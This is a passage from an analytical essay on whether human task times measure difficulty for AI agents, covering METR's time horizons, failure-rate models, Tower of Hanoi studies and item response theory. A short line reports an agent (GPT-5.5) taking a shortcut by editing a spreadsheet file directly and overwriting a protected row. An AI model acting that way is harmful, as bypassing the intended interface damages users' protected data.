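METR argues that errors in task times have little effect on the growth rate, which its forecasts mainly depend on. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, which starts from o1's horizon and assumes a doubling time of 218 days, reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) takes about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving every horizon adds one doubling, which delays the date by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

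This argument holds fully if the thinking share is constant, because a constant share multiplies every horizon by the same number. It also shows that moderate differences in thinking share between kinds of work have little effect on long-range forecasts. If month-long projects involve twice the thinking share of METR's tasks, systems would reach a one-month horizon on them only one doubling time later.

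To test the effect of random errors, Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task time by a random factor based on the spread among baseliners and recalculated the trend, 10,000 times. METR reports that this had minimal effect on the results. Thinking shares that vary randomly among tasks of the same length would have much the same effect as these errors, so the finding applies to them too, but only for the growth rate. The test doesn't show that the 80% horizons, or the 50% horizons of the best systems, are right.

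METR relies on the wide range of its task lengths to limit the effect of errors that change with task length. Its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, which is a little over 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, the true range would be one doubling smaller, and the long-run doubling time would be about 8% longer. A thinking share that rose from 25% to 75% over the same range would change the doubling time by 12%. A fixed overhead matters even less over the full range, because SWAA's timing rules exclude most of it and it is only a small part of the longest tasks.

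The same errors can distort a trend much more over a shorter period. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, of six months each. METR's argument about the range of task lengths therefore supports the long-run trend but not claims about recent acceleration. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured times.

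## Whether long runs of easy steps make AI systems fail

The calculations in the previous section assumed that mechanical time adds nothing to a task's difficulty. But an AI system might have a small chance of going wrong at every step, however easy. In that case, long tasks would be hard mainly because they have many steps, and an hour of renaming settings would be about as likely to cause a failure as an hour of debugging.

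### A constant failure rate

The simplest model of this kind comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It gives each AI system a fixed failure rate per minute, r, which is the chance that the system goes irrecoverably wrong in the work that takes a person one minute:

chance of success = exp(−r × t)

Here t is the task time in minutes. The chance of success halves each time t increases by ln 2 / r minutes, so every system has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. A half-life of two hours corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.58% per minute. The table compares this model with METR's success curve for a system with a two-hour horizon.

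| Task time | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |

We would expect a constant failure rate if a task were a chain of steps that all have to succeed, with the same risk in each minute of work. At a constant rate, a system with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days' work.

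Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six AI agents. They fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, with one number to estimate for each agent instead of two. His model predicts that an 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter (15 minutes compared with 59), which he considers close enough given the noise. But METR found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so his model seems to consistently predict 80% horizons that are too long relative to the 50% horizons.

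Ord calls the evidence "merely suggestive". He did not compare the two curves statistically, and he does not know whether the model holds outside METR's tasks. In a footnote, he points out that some tasks may have a higher failure rate per minute than others. Averaging over such tasks would make the average success rate fall more slowly than an exponential curve, even if the failure rate were constant within each task.

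People's success also falls more slowly than a constant-rate model predicts. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which gives 0.4%, so the gap is larger than he says. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, or because the average combines people of different ability.

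### Separate rates for mechanical and thinking time

The model can allow for different kinds of work by giving each its own failure rate:

chance of success = exp(−r_m × m − r_c × c)

Here m is mechanical time and c is thinking time. If the two rates are equal, this is the original model. If r_m is zero, only thinking time matters, as in the previous section.

Suppose a system has a half-life of 600 minutes for mechanical work and 30 minutes for thinking. An hour-long task with 50 mechanical minutes and 10 thinking minutes takes 50/600 + 10/30, or 0.42 half-lives, so the system succeeds 75% of the time. If the task instead has 10 mechanical minutes and 50 thinking minutes, it takes 1.68 half-lives and the system succeeds 31% of the time. The next table shows how the success rates on both tasks change with the mechanical half-life when the thinking half-life stays at 30 minutes.

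| Mechanical half-life | 50 mechanical, 10 thinking | 10 mechanical, 50 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanical failures | 79% | 31% |
| 600 minutes | 75% | 31% |
| 60 minutes | 45% | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 25% |

If mechanical work has a half-life of 600 minutes, ignoring mechanical time would cause little error. A mechanical minute then carries one-twentieth the risk of a thinking minute, so mechanical work causes most of the risk only when thinking takes up less than about 5% of the task. If the half-life is 60 minutes, ignoring mechanical time would be a serious mistake for the first task.

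The example also shows the effect described in the footnote. If a benchmark's hour-long tasks are split evenly between the two kinds, the system succeeds on 53% of them. A single constant rate would then predict 28% on two-hour tasks and 8% on four-hour tasks. If the thinking shares stay the same, the actual averages are 33% and 16%, because success on the mostly mechanical tasks falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

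METR's horizons put an upper limit on the mechanical failure rate. If a system succeeds half the time on a task, its mechanical half-life must be at least as long as the mechanical part of the task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If thinking takes up 25% of a task of that length, the other nine hours are mechanical, so the mechanical half-life must be at least nine hours. With a horizon of five hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the minimum would be almost four hours. For o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes, the same calculation gives a minimum of 29 minutes.

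The average failure rate for mechanical work in METR's mostly text-based software tasks has become low. But this average includes time spent waiting, when an AI system can hardly go wrong, and some kinds of mechanical work could be much riskier than the average.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires almost no thinking from a person. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. It then receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "table" is 14 and "river" is −9, the total after both words is 5. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

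In one experiment, models received one word per turn and had to answer without generating any reasoning text. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same result.

However, the error rate rose during the run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of earlier answers that the model could see. The more wrong answers they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models were almost perfect at that turn. Mistakes apparently led to more mistakes, whereas people usually get better at a simple task as they repeat it. When errors build up this way, doubling the mechanical time reduces success by more than the constant-rate model predicts.

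Reasoning models did not have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 that generate reasoning text before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Reasoning text also helped models complete more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six numbers when it had to answer directly, while R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, could add up over 100.

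The table shows the largest number of steps that each of four reasoning models could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The other columns assume a constant error rate, and the last also assumes that a person needs ten seconds per step.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors | Half-life in human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps | 19 hours |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps | 3.7 hours |
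| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps | 3.3 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps | 1 hour |

On the same assumptions, Qwen3-32B has a half-life of at most two and a half minutes when it generates no reasoning text. The failure rate for mechanical work therefore depends on the model and on how much text it generates as it works, and the result for Qwen3-32B is weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026.

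Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task, adding up numbers, as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because an agent doing real work usually has many possible actions to choose from. But their scoring counts any mistake as a failure, while in real work a programmer or an agent can often notice a mistake and undo it.

### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list every move. They also tested the models on three other puzzles, including River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without certain people being left together.

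The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each did well on small puzzles but failed every time on large enough ones. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

The collapse could instead come from small errors in carrying out a known method, which is how Sinha and colleagues interpret it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. The table assumes that every move has the same error rate and takes ten tokens to write down.

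| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Under 0.01% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A model that makes one mistake in 100 moves would solve most five-disk puzzles but almost no nine-disk ones, even though its ability to reason is the same for both.

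Output limits are another possible cause. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, which is less than two tokens per move for 15 disks, so no model could have listed all the moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models wrote a short program to print the moves for 15 disks instead of listing them. The models did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The tests were preliminary, but they show the models knew the method.

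The output limit can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. At ten tokens per move, the full solution fits within the limit for puzzles of up to 12 disks, but success had already fallen sharply after five or six. Random slips don't explain everything either, because the models also stopped reasoning early. Shojaee and colleagues found that as the puzzles approached the size at which models always failed, the models generated less reasoning text, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

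The results for River Crossing are harder to use. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, so a model's failure to solve them is not evidence about its abilities.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also objects to using the number of moves to measure difficulty. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a Blocks World puzzle, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, can require a search through many options even when the solution is only a few moves long. This would explain why AI models can make over 100 correct Hanoi moves but struggle with much shorter planning problems. Total task time has the same problem, since both measures treat easy and hard steps as equal. The puzzle results therefore fit a model with two failure rates better than a model with one, although the evidence comes from AI models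 released in early 2025 or before.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not generate separate reasoning text, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

The system makes a new call to the model for each move. Each call contains only the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions. The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong. It keeps collecting answers until one has appeared three more times than any other, then passes that answer to the next call.

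If each answer is right with probability p, the right answer wins the vote with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. Suppose the model makes one error in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves. A lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%, because it reduces the error rate per move to about one in a billion.

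This calculation requires errors to be independent. A few moves were unusually difficult for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of times the model made two mistakes in a row on the same move. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, more votes will make the system more likely to choose that answer.

Voting helped much less in the work by Sinha and colleagues, where taking the majority answer improved results only marginally. One likely reason is that each vote covered a larger piece of work. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because two long answers rarely match exactly. Starting each call with a short, correct description of the puzzle also keeps models from copying their own earlier mistakes.

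The result shows that the failure rate for some mechanical work can be made extremely small, even with a weak model. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, which is normally part of the thinking in a task. They also knew that each step required only the current positions of the disks, whereas an agent fixing a program often has to find out which information matters. A short program can solve Tower of Hanoi with far less computation, so the method is most useful for steps that are simple but require understanding language.

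### Adding comments to ten files

One issue in METR's repository asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Kwa and colleagues call it the simplest of the issues for maintainers, who needed less than five minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never produced an acceptable solution in about 30 combined attempts. This looks like good evidence that AI systems fail at mechanical work.

Under the half-life model, the failures are less surprising if the task is treated as 93 minutes long, the time the contractor needed. With a half-life of 39 minutes, o1 should succeed at a task of that length only 19% of the time. It should succeed at a five-minute task 91% of the time, which would make eight failures in eight attempts almost impossible. At 93 minutes, the chance that all three models would fail every attempt is about 5%. It is higher if a model tends to repeat the same mistake, as often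 happens in repeated attempts at one task.

The difficulty was therefore probably in deciding what the comments should say, not in typing them. A maintainer already knew this and what each file was for, while the models had to work it out from the code. The issue is better evidence that a short task can include the hidden work of understanding the code than that long runs of easy steps make models fail.

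METR's review of failed attempts on its benchmark tasks is more direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues labelled 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
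| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating failed actions, a weakness in long tasks, was the most common cause of failure for GPT-4 but had nearly disappeared with o1. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, often before it had looked at all the relevant code. Someone timing a person on the same task would record looking at the rest of the code as mechanical time, but o1's mistake was the decision to stop looking. The two models failed on different tasks, so the counts do not show how much rarer each kind of failure became.

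### Working through a screen

Mechanical work has caused AI systems the most obvious trouble when they use a mouse and a screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that the best systems of March 2025 had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, a set of web tasks in which they could read the page as text.

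The size of the gap is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, not results for each task, so it assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks. It found that computer-use horizons were two years behind the others but doubling about as quickly. The gap on OSWorld has since closed, as GPT-6 Astra now outscores the students who were timed on the benchmark's tasks.

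*OSWorld 2.0* shows that tasks people finish quickly can still be hard for agents. It groups tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and classes a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points.

| Time for a skilled person | Hard for agents | Easy for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | Not reported |
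| Over 2 hours | 76.3% | Not reported |

Longer tasks were harder, as both failure-rate models predict. But only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy, far fewer than expected if failures depended on human time alone. The developers attribute this to work that people do almost without effort, such as closing a moving pop-up or looking at an edited video to see whether it came out right. In one booking task, the agent correctly identified the button that closed a pop-up, but the pop-up moved before the agent clicked.

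The 44.4% figure for short tasks probably means four tasks out of only nine, because the percentages fit groups of 9, 61 and 38 tasks, which add up to the benchmark's 108. The five models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is good evidence that human time can fail to reflect important difficulties, but not of how common those difficulties are for the best current systems.

### Which mechanical work is safe

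AI systems are least likely to fail at mechanical work when the rule is explicit, the system has all the necessary information, and something checks the result. Renaming a setting in 200 files meets these conditions if the agent can write a script and the program has good tests. The script replaces hundreds of separate edits, each of which could go wrong, with one piece of code. If the steps can't be turned into code, writing out the reasoning and voting across repeated attempts can still make errors rare.

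Taking in more material doesn't necessarily add much risk of failure either. METR found that a video's length was a poor guide to how hard questions about it were. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If every minute of video carried the same risk, the model should have answered almost no questions about the longer videos correctly, except by lucky guesses. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps. The same could be true of a long document with one relevant passage, but not of a contract in which every clause matters.

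Mechanical work is much riskier when the system has to notice something that no instruction tells it to look for. In a purchasing task from *OSWorld 2.0*, new messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers while agents were working, and the agents often kept following the old rules. A person can notice and read such a message in a few seconds, so it adds almost nothing to human task time. Similarly, an agent can safely wait for a test to finish unless a colleague may change the request in the meantime.

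Agents can also make mistakes when they have to keep many details consistent, even if each one is easy to copy. In a long expense claim, agents found the right receipts and rules but lost exact amounts and attachments before submitting. They could have caught some of these errors by checking, but every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from problems and repairing mistakes. Shortcuts can also remove cues that would have prevented an error. When GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's file directly instead of using the application, it overwrote a protected row.

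A single rate for mechanical time therefore combines work that almost never fails with work that fails often. Ten minutes spent running a well-tested script and ten minutes spent tracking changing instructions would count equally in m, although the tracking could easily be riskier than ten minutes of hard debugging.

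## Whether human thinking time measures difficulty

Even a perfect method for removing reading, typing and waiting from a task time would show only how long people think about the task. METR's success curve requires a measure of how likely an AI system is to fail. Thinking time would provide that only if AI systems fail most often on the tasks people think about for longest. Educational testing researchers have long studied a similar link in people, and one influential approach treats the time a question takes and its difficulty as separate quantities.

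### Difficulty and time intensity

Van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, uses one equation for whether a person answers a question correctly and another for how long the answer takes. Leaving out an allowance for lucky guesses, the first is:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × (θ − d))

Here θ is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the sigmoid function does. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The second equation comes from van der Linden's *A lognormal model for response times on test items*:

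ln(time) = β − τ + random variation

The question's time intensity, β, is how much time it tends to take, and τ is the person's speed. Difficulty appears only in the first equation and time intensity only in the second.

Two puzzles show how far apart the ratings can be. Nearly everyone who knows the rules of sudoku can finish an easy one, though it may take ten minutes. The other puzzle is a short riddle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people quickly say ten cents, but the answer is five. The ratings below are made up, and the results are for someone whose ability and speed are both zero, with the parameter a set to 1 and time in seconds.

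| Puzzle | Difficulty (d) | Chance of success | Time intensity (β) | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sudoku | −1.5 | 93% | 6.4 | 10 minutes |
| Bat and ball | 1.0 | 16% | 3.0 | 20 seconds |

Someone twice as fast would need five minutes for the sudoku and ten seconds for the riddle, with the same chances of success. Someone with an ability of 1 would take as long as before, but would have a 99% chance of solving the sudoku and a 50% chance of solving the riddle. Both puzzles consist almost entirely of thinking, so subtracting the mechanical time would still leave the sudoku rated about 30 times as hard as the riddle.

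METR's task times are closer to time intensities than to difficulties. METR rates a task by the geometric mean of its successful baseliners' times, which is an ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the rating therefore estimates the task's time intensity, β, minus the average speed of those baseliners. METR's success curve uses this logarithm in place of the difficulty term in item response theory, the family of models that includes van der Linden's first equation. Researchers can also use item response theory to estimate difficulty directly from AI systems' results.

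Difficulty and time intensity can still be related. Van der Linden's framework has a second layer that describes how they vary together across a set of questions, and his 2005 report of the same title explains how to predict one from the other. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how strongly the two are correlated in that set. On METR's tasks, AI success falls fairly steadily as the logarithm of human time rises, so human time is a good proxy for difficulty there. A benchmark with many sudokus and riddles would not show the same pattern.

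### When extra time goes with success

The time a task requires also differs from the time a person chooses to spend on it. Van der Linden discusses an older model by Roskam that adds the logarithm of the time spent to the person's ability, so taking longer raises the chance of success. In METR's formula, a longer time lowers that chance. The two are compatible because Roskam's time is what one person spends on one question, while METR's is what skilled people typically need for a task. But any recorded time reflects both, so a baseliner may take an hour because the task was demanding or because they were careful.

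*The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) examined whether people who spent longer on a task were more likely to get it right. The data came from the 2010 German field test of an international survey of adult skills, in which 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 worked on a laptop without a time limit. In one of the 49 reading tasks, people searched a list of preschool rules for the latest time that children should arrive. The 18 problem-solving tasks involved simulated websites, email and other software. Each person did only some of the tasks, so each task had 113 to 191 answers.

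The model predicts success from the person's skill, the easiness of the task and the logarithm of the time spent. A positive effect of time means slower people did better than expected from their skill and the task's easiness.

| | Reading | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for an average person on an average task | 65% | 33% |
| Average effect of time | −0.61 | +0.56 |
| Effect for a skilled person on an easy task | −1.90 | −0.62 |
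| Effect for a less skilled person on a hard task | +0.55 | +1.69 |

If the model uses natural logarithms, taking twice as long would go with a fall in the chance of success from 65% to about 55% in reading, and a rise from 33% to about 42% in problem solving. The last two rows show that the relationship also varied within each domain. In both reading and problem solving, extra time went with failure when a skilled person did an easy task, and with success when a weaker person did a hard one.

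Goldhammer and colleagues attribute this to differences in how automatic the tasks are. A practised reader finds a fact in a short text with little deliberate effort, so a slow answer suggests trouble. People have to work through an unfamiliar problem step by step, and taking longer suggests that they did. Goldhammer and colleagues acknowledge that motivation could produce a similar pattern, since people who care more may think harder as well as longer. Nobody told the participants how fast to work, so the results do not show that slowing down would have helped anyone.

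These effects show that a minute of human time doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty. If one baseliner takes twice as long as another to write a routine data-conversion script, the extra minutes may well come from confusion about an unfamiliar tool. Much of that confusion would count as thinking time and make the task look harder, even though the task is the same. But the effects are differences between people on the same task, while METR compares different tasks, so they don't show that long tasks are easy.

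One of the problem-solving tasks comes close to testing the division of time into parts. People saw a page of search results linking to five job sites and had to bookmark the two that required neither registration nor a fee. Among the 182 people analysed, total time had no significant relationship with success. When Goldhammer and colleagues split the time by page, more time on the two correct sites was associated with success (an effect of +0.96), and more time on the results page was associated with failure (−1.78). Time on the other three sites made no significant difference. The times by page accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success, by a measure suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

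Dividing the time helped here, but the useful division was between pages, not between mechanical work and thinking. People read and thought on every page. The results page didn't show which sites met the conditions, so thinking about it was wasted, while careful reading of the right pages helped. A total for thinking time would have combined the useful and the wasted thought.

### Time and felt effort

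Minutes of thinking can also differ in how demanding they are. Twenty minutes spent naming variables adds as much to thinking time as twenty minutes spent tracing an intermittent crash. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the time tasks took with the effort people reported. In the study, 836 people completed tasks alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The 24 tasks each took less than five minutes and ranged from naming an Olympic medalist to summarising a long article. After each task, people answered five questions about how demanding, rushed and stressful it was, how hard they had to work and how successful they felt.

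Completion time and reported effort correlated at 0.26, so time accounted for only about 7% of the variation in effort. This is probably partly because people used the rating scale differently, and feeling rushed or stressed is not the same as having to think hard. The tasks also covered a narrow range of lengths, and the correlation would almost certainly be higher over a range from seconds to days.

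The chatbot lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but average completion times did not differ significantly. Effort fell significantly on 15 tasks, and time on only three. One would expect this if using the chatbot replaced some of the thinking with typing prompts and reading replies. Thinking time would then follow effort better than total time does.

Yu and colleagues divided the time people spent with the chatbot into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply and dealing with it afterwards. Waiting took less than three seconds on average. The other two parts both mix mechanical work with thinking. On a logic problem, people spent almost two minutes longer on what followed the reply than on writing the prompt, because the chatbot's explanations were long and hard to follow. People probably did a good deal of thinking in that time, although it looks like reading.

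### How long reasoning models think

Human effort is useful for METR's purpose only if it corresponds to something in AI systems. Reasoning models allow one comparison, because the length of the text they generate before answering roughly measures how much work they did. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared this length with human response times. Longer text predicted longer response times, both among problems of the same kind and across different kinds of problem.

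*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) summarises the results for seven kinds of reasoning problem, including arithmetic, formal logic and abstract patterns. The correlations between the length of the AI's reasoning and average human times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, so reasoning length accounts for between 12% and 79% of the variation in those times.

Human response time and the length of a model's reasoning could correlate partly because longer problems take people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controls for this in problems where people choose between possible explanations. Problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time, so the analysis removed the part of both human time and reasoning length that problem length could predict. The remaining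 differences in time and reasoning length still correlated, and the correlation was highly significant for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

This correction is a statistical version of the subtraction Donders attempted with reaction times, and it has a similar weakness. If longer problems also require more inference, the correction removes some thinking time along with the reading time. A correlation that remains after the correction is therefore fairly good evidence that human thinking time and model effort are related on these problems.

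The match also doesn't seem to depend on how much a model is told to think. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings on six reasoning tasks and found nearly the same average match with human times at each setting. They suggest that models learn during training which problems need more work.

But a model's reasoning length can match human time even when human time doesn't predict whether the model will fail. Suppose people take 5 seconds on each problem in one set and 50 seconds on each problem in another, and a model writes 500 tokens per problem in the first set and 5,000 in the second. Its reasoning length matches human time perfectly whether it answers every problem correctly or fails half the problems in each set, and in both cases its failure rate is the same for short and long problems. METR's curve depends on how the failure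 rate changes with human time, which reasoning length alone cannot show.

There is some evidence of a connection with accuracy. In a reply to critics cited in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), De Varda and colleagues maintain that reasoning traces are linked to accuracy. For language models that answer without generating reasoning first, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* cites research on logic problems in which models were more confident about the answers that people reached quickly. A model's confidence is more closely related to success than the length of its reasoning is, though a model can be confidently wrong. All of this research concerns short, self-contained problems, where an AI system can't lose track of a long job or stop before it has looked at all the code.

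### Equal time, unequal expertise

Removing the mechanical time would not answer Filan's worry about the multiplication and the differential equation. Nearly all the time spent on either is thinking, so they would still be rated as equal.

In test theory, the difference in difficulty between the multiplication and the equation depends on who takes the test. If 80% of adults can do the multiplication and 2% can solve the equation, a random sample of adults would give them very different difficulties. Mathematics students, who are like METR's baseliners in their expertise, would succeed at nearly all of both, and the difference would mostly disappear.

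Human task times leave out the years a person spent learning the necessary skills. This is an advantage when AI systems already have those skills. Current models have generally learned the relevant mathematics, for example, so the years a person spends learning calculus are a poor guide to whether a model will solve an equation. But if a tool or technique barely appears in a model's training data, lack of expertise could be the main obstacle, and neither total time nor thinking time would reveal it.

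Filan also asked Rein on AXRP why METR doesn't use people's ratings of difficulty, or the share of people who succeed. Rein said he would expect both to reflect expertise, which ordinary benchmarks already measure. He also considers failures hard to interpret. A baseliner may fail because METR misjudged their skills, the computer set-up broke, or they got bored. Some may abandon a hard task early to try for the bonus on another. A success at least shows that someone can do the task in the time they took. Rein said METR had compared some alternatives but had not tried them all.

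### Kinds of difficulty that share no unit

A more general objection is that time is the wrong kind of quantity for measuring difficulty. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and doubts that this made Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need physical work, computation, persuasion or scientific insight. The essay's examples include shovelling a canal across Mexico, factoring the first trillion digits of π and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine.

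Separating thinking time would answer part of this. It would remove nearly all of the shovelling and most of the sailing, so a canal would no longer count as harder than a theorem just because it takes longer. It wouldn't help with the other comparisons, because a negotiator and a physicist may both think for a thousand hours, and we couldn't tell from that number whose problem an AI system is more likely to solve.

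The essay also proposes testing the time horizon on people. If it captures something basic about ability, it should help explain what made Isaac Newton or James Watt unusually productive, and the essay's author can't see how it would. One commenter replied that a measure of AI ability doesn't have to pass this test. Working memory, for example, limits people and so helps explain differences between them, but it might explain very little about minds with vastly more of it. This reply defends the time horizon, but it also weakens the case for using human thinking time to measure difficulty for AI. If AI systems have different limits from people, they may not fail where people have to stop and think.

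Another commenter said the simplest question one can ask about the mental steps behind a solution is how long they take by the clock. Clock time can overstate difficulty, because the person being timed may miss an easy method, and a contest problem can become easy for anyone with the right tool. Thinking time can overstate difficulty for the same reasons. If a mathematician spends three hours thinking about a problem that a standard theorem settles in a minute, all three hours count as thinking time.

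Both sides accept that a measure can be useful without capturing anything fundamental. The essay's author accepts that tasks often get harder as they take longer, other things being equal, and that odd measures sometimes predict well. He or she mainly doubts that progress on METR's well-specified tasks is good evidence about abilities such as inventing new kinds of AI. A commenter compared METR's trend with scaling laws, in which a language model's average prediction error forecasts many other abilities, though the reason isn't fully understood. On that view, researchers should decide whether to use thinking time by checking which measure predicts better, rather than by arguing about what difficulty means.

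### Thinking time and the number of actions

Rein's intuition is that task time reflects the number of actions a task requires. That is a reason to keep some of the mechanical time, since much of it is spent on actions such as opening files, entering commands and checking the output. The table compares two invented tasks in which every action takes 30 seconds of mechanical work.

| Task | Actions | Mechanical time | Thinking time | Total time |
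|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a website to a new server | 60 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Find one subtle error in a formula | 5 | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

The tasks are equally difficult when measured by thinking time. But if AI systems fail mainly because they have trouble carrying out sequences of actions, the move is much harder for them, and only total time reflects this. Subtracting the mechanical time would then make the scale less accurate.

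Total time is still a poor measure of how many actions a task takes, since waiting and reading can add hours but few actions. On Rein's view, it would make more sense to remove only waiting, and perhaps long stretches of reading. Rein considers counting the actions directly a reasonable alternative, but expects the count to be harder to estimate than time.

It is also unclear whether to count the human's actions or the agent's. In September 2025, Rein told AXRP that agents took about 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each one. A person working for several hours would enter far more commands and edits. Agents often combine many human steps into one script, so the human count can overstate how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

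Some of METR's tasks fit poorly with the idea of counting actions. In one, the person has to attack a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code, by finding two inputs that produce the same code. This requires knowing the published attacks on MD5, choosing the right one and adapting it. Rein conceded that the task perhaps depends more on expertise than on the number of actions.

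The two views make opposite predictions about such a task. If the number of actions determines difficulty, AI systems should do better on it than its long task time suggests, because relatively few of those hours involve separate steps. If thinking time determines difficulty, AI systems should do worse, because people spend so much of the time thinking. A single task couldn't show which view is right, and in this case Rein believed that METR had only estimated the human time.

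## Tests of whether separated time predicts AI failure better

No published study seems to have timed the parts of people's work separately and used those times to predict whether AI systems succeed. Of the studies that come close, a few measure thinking and mechanical effort separately but mainly compare those measures with effort or time, and others predict success on unseen tasks but leave out human time.

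### People and agents on the same terminal tasks

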